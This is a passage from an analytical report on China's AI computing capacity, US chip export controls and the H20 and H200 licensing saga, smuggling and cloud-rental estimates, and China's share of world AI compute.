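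More than a year later, CAICT still found uneven loads at AI centres. Large operators may do better. According to People's Posts and Telecommunications News, China Telecom's scheduling platform had raised the use of its resources above 75%, but this figure comes from an industry newspaper and covers only one company's platform. None of these accounts gives a national utilisation rate for accelerators.

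The 2025 data survey allows a rough estimate of how much AI computing capacity was used. It found that AI models processed about 21,100 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) during the year, Liu Yuanyuan reported. If each token took 200 billion operations, as in a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, the total would be about 4 × 10^27 operations. That is 13% of what 1,000 EFLOPS of AI capacity, roughly the average for 2025, could perform in a year at its theoretical peak. The estimate leaves out training and most scientific work, and no real centre runs at its peak, so it does not prove that the rest of the capacity was idle.

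By September 2026, officials were openly putting more emphasis on use. China Daily reported that He Baohong, another CAICT chief engineer, told the annual computing conference that policy attention had moved from building facilities to whether companies could find and use them. MIIT's chief engineer, Zhong Zhihong, listed more efficient use among the ministry's next steps.

### The target for 2030

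MIIT's next five-year plan for the communications industry, published in September 2026, sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI capacity by 2030, up from 1,590 in 2025. The indicator table does not specify a number format, but its 2025 figure matches the National Data Administration's figure for FP16. The plan's 13 main indicators do not include total computing capacity or AI's share of it. The plan also calls for better use of computing resources, but none of the indicators measures this.

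The new target requires growth of about 44% a year:

(9,800 / 1,590)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 44%

This is far below the 177% that MIIT reported for the year to June 2026, but the amounts are much larger. If China kept adding about 300 EFLOPS a quarter, as in the first half of 2026, it would have around 7,600 EFLOPS by the end of 2030, over a fifth short of the target. To reach it, companies would have to install more each year or replace old accelerators with much faster ones.

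MIIT does not expect total spending to rise in proportion to AI capacity. It puts cumulative investment in information infrastructure at 3.8 trillion yuan for 2026–2030, compared with 3.7 trillion in the previous five years. *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (Ma, 2026) gives the new total as $566 billion. These sums also cover networks, so money could shift from mobile base stations to AI centres. Even with such a shift, a sixfold rise in AI capacity on a nearly flat budget would depend on each yuan buying much more computing power than before.

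## How US chip export controls affected the build-out

The American company Nvidia held about 95% of China's AI-server market in 2020, according to CAICT. Since October 2022 the US has restricted sales of Nvidia's best accelerators to China, and since 2025 the Chinese government has also limited purchases of chips that the US allows. Chinese companies kept adding capacity with weaker chips that were legal to sell to China, smuggled chips and a growing number of domestic ones. The controls changed which chips they installed but probably had little effect on whether China reached 300 EFLOPS.

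### How the rules measure a chip

The US Commerce Department's rule of October 2022 restricted chips that passed two thresholds at once. The first was a score of 4,800, calculated from a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it processes:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit (FP16) operations per second, so its score under the US export rules is 312 × 16 = 4,992. A chip that runs twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16 gets the same score in both formats, but its EFLOPS rating is twice as high in 8 bits.

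The second threshold was 600 gigabytes per second for a chip's links to other chips. Nvidia slowed these links on the A100 and H100 and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. The new chips were as fast as the originals in AI number formats, so the first rule did not reduce how much each chip added to an EFLOPS count.

The department closed this gap on 17 October 2023, nine days after the date of the 2023 plan. It dropped the link-speed test and restricted any data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more, now called total processing performance (TPP). It also added a measure to stop companies from combining many small, powerful chips:

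performance density = TPP / chip area in square millimetres

The controls extended to weaker chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fall just below these limits. The table uses Nvidia's ratings for the fastest version of each chip and an area of 814 square millimetres.

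| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense FP16 speed (teraflops) | 989 | 148 | 989 |
| TPP | 15,824 | 2,368 | 15,824 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 3,350 | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| Chips per EFLOPS, dense FP16 | 1,011 | 6,757 | 1,011 |
| Standard FP32 speed (teraflops) | 67 | 44 | 67 |
| Chips per EFLOPS, standard FP32 | 14,900 | 22,700 | 14,900 |

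The H20 has only 15% of the H100's FP16 computing speed, but it reads from memory about a fifth faster. Training a model takes a lot of arithmetic, so the H20 is a poor substitute for that work. Memory speed is usually the limit when a model generates text for a few users at a time, so an H20 can match or beat an H100 at that task.

In standard FP32, the H20 has about two thirds of the H100's speed. If officials used the FP32 rating in the infrastructure count, replacing every H100 with an H20 would lower the AI part of the total by about a third, even though FP16 speed would fall by 85%.

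In March 2021, according to CAICT, the Chinese start-up Iluvatar CoreX announced a chip rated at 147 teraflops in FP16, almost the same as Nvidia's H20. Chinese companies still later spent billions of dollars on H20s, probably because of the H20's memory, Nvidia's software and the number of chips Nvidia could supply.

### The H20 ban, the H200 and Beijing's own limits

In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. The US lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited imports, as the research institute Epoch AI recounts in *Diversion and resale* (2026).

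The US went further after a 2025 summit between the two countries' presidents, when Donald Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, put the new policy into effect in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse applications to export such chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, defines memory bandwidth as the total rate at which data moves between a chip and its memory. The H200 is within both limits, but Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds the first, with a TPP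 of about 36,000.

Exporters must show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and may ship China at most half as many units of a product as they ship to US customers. An independent US laboratory must test samples before export. The government also imposed a 25% tariff on the chips when they pass through the US from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

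American approval led to few deliveries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, approved between December 2025 and May 2026, but the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026). In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible. The first H200s entered China under Chinese import licences in August. The American allowance for each buyer was up to 100,000 chips, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland.

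By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). They would provide about 593 EFLOPS in FP16, or 27% of the AI capacity that MIIT reported for June 2026 on the same basis. The stockpile figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) gives licensed sales of $2.4 billion for the quarter to 25 October. That is only $4,000 per stockpiled chip, far below the price of an H200, so if the estimate is right, most of the stock must have come from other sales.

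Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. By then, several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, or roughly 10 EFLOPS in FP16. US export controls alone therefore cannot explain how few American chips reached China in 2026.

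### Legal and smuggled chips

Chips that complied with the rules supplied a large part of the growth. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 ban. Epoch AI counts these as about 220,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one H100 in 8-bit calculations, a unit that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also uses. Based on the ratings above, the imports amount to about 1.5 million H20s with a combined 218 EFLOPS in FP16, more than a quarter of the 788 EFLOPS that MIIT reported for June 2025.

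Chinese companies also stockpiled A800s and H800s, which were legal to sell to China for about a year. The October 2023 rule banned further sales but did not affect the chips already there. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and released it more than a year after the ban.

Smuggling added more, though estimates vary widely. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. It used two methods to estimate the range. The first added up chips that had allegedly left legal supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each might sell. Half of the known volume comes from one US case, in which prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion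 of equipment to a front company.

The main unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI allows for a detection rate of 10% to 80%. Its result is close to estimates by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and by ChinaTalk, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI built on the think tank's work. Trade data offer a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Differences in how customs offices record goods could explain some of the gap.

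Smuggled chips may also help to explain the official total of 1,590 EFLOPS. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025, or roughly 1,190 EFLOPS in FP16. Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips raises this to about 1,840 EFLOPS. The official total falls between the two, so it is plausible, but this does not show that officials counted smuggled chips. Owners might hide them, although selling restricted chips is not illegal in China.

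### Domestic chips and their limits

Huawei is the leading Chinese supplier. Its Ascend accelerators overtook Nvidia's as the main source of new AI computing power in China in the year to April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The comparison uses rated speed, which does not account for software, and excludes smuggled chips. Official Nvidia sales also stopped for part of that year, which would have raised Huawei's share even if its output had not grown.

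Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's Ascend data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Two shortages limit China's production of accelerators. Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, so they produce fewer good chips, and those chips are larger and less efficient. Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and supply it with data quickly. The US restricted exports of this memory to China in December 2024.

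Some American critics of the controls argue that selling chips to China would slow Huawei by taking away its customers. IFP, a Washington think tank that opposes such sales, replies that Huawei is held back by a lack of manufacturing equipment rather than weak demand, and that Beijing can create demand by restricting imports. Beijing's treatment of the H200 in 2026 fits the claim about import restrictions.

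According to official figures, China's AI capacity rose by 595 EFLOPS in FP16 in the first half of 2026, equal to about 600,000 H100s, while legal H200 deliveries were negligible. Huawei and smaller Chinese chipmakers probably supplied much of the increase, but smuggled chips, older stock and better reporting could all have contributed.

### Computing rented abroad

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. US rules generally allow this, subject to checks on the user and the purpose. But US regulators still refuse by default to license the same chips for a Chinese company's own data centre abroad.

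The amount of US computing power that China rents through the cloud is unknown. Cloud providers do not publish it and do not appear to report it to the US government. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is about the same as the median estimate for chips smuggled into China, and the upper figure is several times all the AI computing power in China.

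China's national totals almost certainly exclude this capacity. MIIT's survey runs through Chinese local governments, so it has no obvious way to include a data centre in Malaysia. CAICT's equipment count covers only shipments within China and leaves out Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, so it would miss the H200s in Hong Kong even if companies were running them there. The official figures may understate the computing power available to Chinese developers, possibly by a large amount.

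### China's share of world AI computing

Independent estimates put China far behind the US, but they measure different things. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites the 15% estimate in the table.

| Source | Date | China's share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | 2020 | 52% | Accelerators shipped over six years, converted to FP32 |
| Tao, citing Epoch AI | 2025 | about 15% | AI computing, probably in known large clusters |
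| Epoch AI, chip owners | End of 2025 | just over 5% | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by Chinese companies, without smuggled chips or computing rented abroad |
| Epoch AI, chip imports | 2022 to 2026 | about 10% | Chips located in China, estimated from customs records and domestic production |

The table does not show that the controls caused a fall from 52% to 5%. CAICT put the US share of world AI computing in 2020 at only 19%, which is hard to reconcile with any later estimate, and its figure uses a different number format. The 15% may be too low, because the Federal Reserve (2026) cautioned that Epoch AI's data on Chinese clusters cover only verified systems and are lower bounds.

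The two newest estimates are easier to reconcile. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents, so adding the median of 660,000 smuggled ones would raise China's share from 5% to between 8% and 9%. In the customs-based estimate, which 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, so the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. The controls are the obvious reason, since they restrict chips by performance.

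Export controls are a less certain explanation for China's falling share of the total. The US accounted for 78% of the AI computing power added in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% of that added since 2022. American cloud companies were spending heavily on data centres in those years, and their share would have risen even if Chinese companies had been free to buy the chips they wanted.

### Two readings of the target

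China very probably exceeded 300 EFLOPS by the end of 2025, more than three years after the first controls. One reading is that the controls failed, because China reached its goal despite Washington's attempt to limit its computing power, and Huawei gained a protected market.

The target was too low and too broad to test the controls. About two thirds of it was general-purpose computing and supercomputing, and the restrictions on AI accelerators barely affect ordinary servers. The AI part, an implied rise of 50 EFLOPS in the two years after 2023, was within reach using chips that the US allowed. The 1.5 million H20s alone come to about 65 EFLOPS at their standard FP32 rating. The official AI figure rose by only about 21 EFLOPS in 2024, so many of these chips may have been counted late or not at all. Even so, China had bought enough of them to cover the planned increase.

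Because the 300 EFLOPS target could not distinguish success from failure, cost and scarcity are better evidence that the controls had an effect. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Prices also suggest scarcity. In October 2026 a Chinese university's procurement result listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan each, or about $65,000, and a quote for an eight-chip server had roughly tripled in a year, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Even at that price, the $18 billion that China spent on H20s would have bought about 276,000 H200s, with a quarter more total FP16 computing power than the H20s, and it would have bought far more H200s at an ordinary price.

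The price rise is weaker evidence about American policy, because demand for AI computing was growing, Beijing was holding back imports, and the prices were quotes rather than completed sales. The early record also shows little sign of a sudden shock. In 2021, before the controls, CAICT forecast that AI would make up 70% of China's computing power by 2023. Its equipment count for 2023 put the share at 66.5%, although Chinese companies could still buy the A800 and H800 for most of that year.

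The controls on memory and chipmaking machines may affect the next target more than the rules on chip sales affected the last one. MIIT's goal for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS of AI capacity, which equals about 9.9 million H100s if it is measured in FP16 like the 2025 baseline. That is around half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If Beijing keeps limiting American chips, Chinese factories will have to supply most of the capacity needed to meet the goal.
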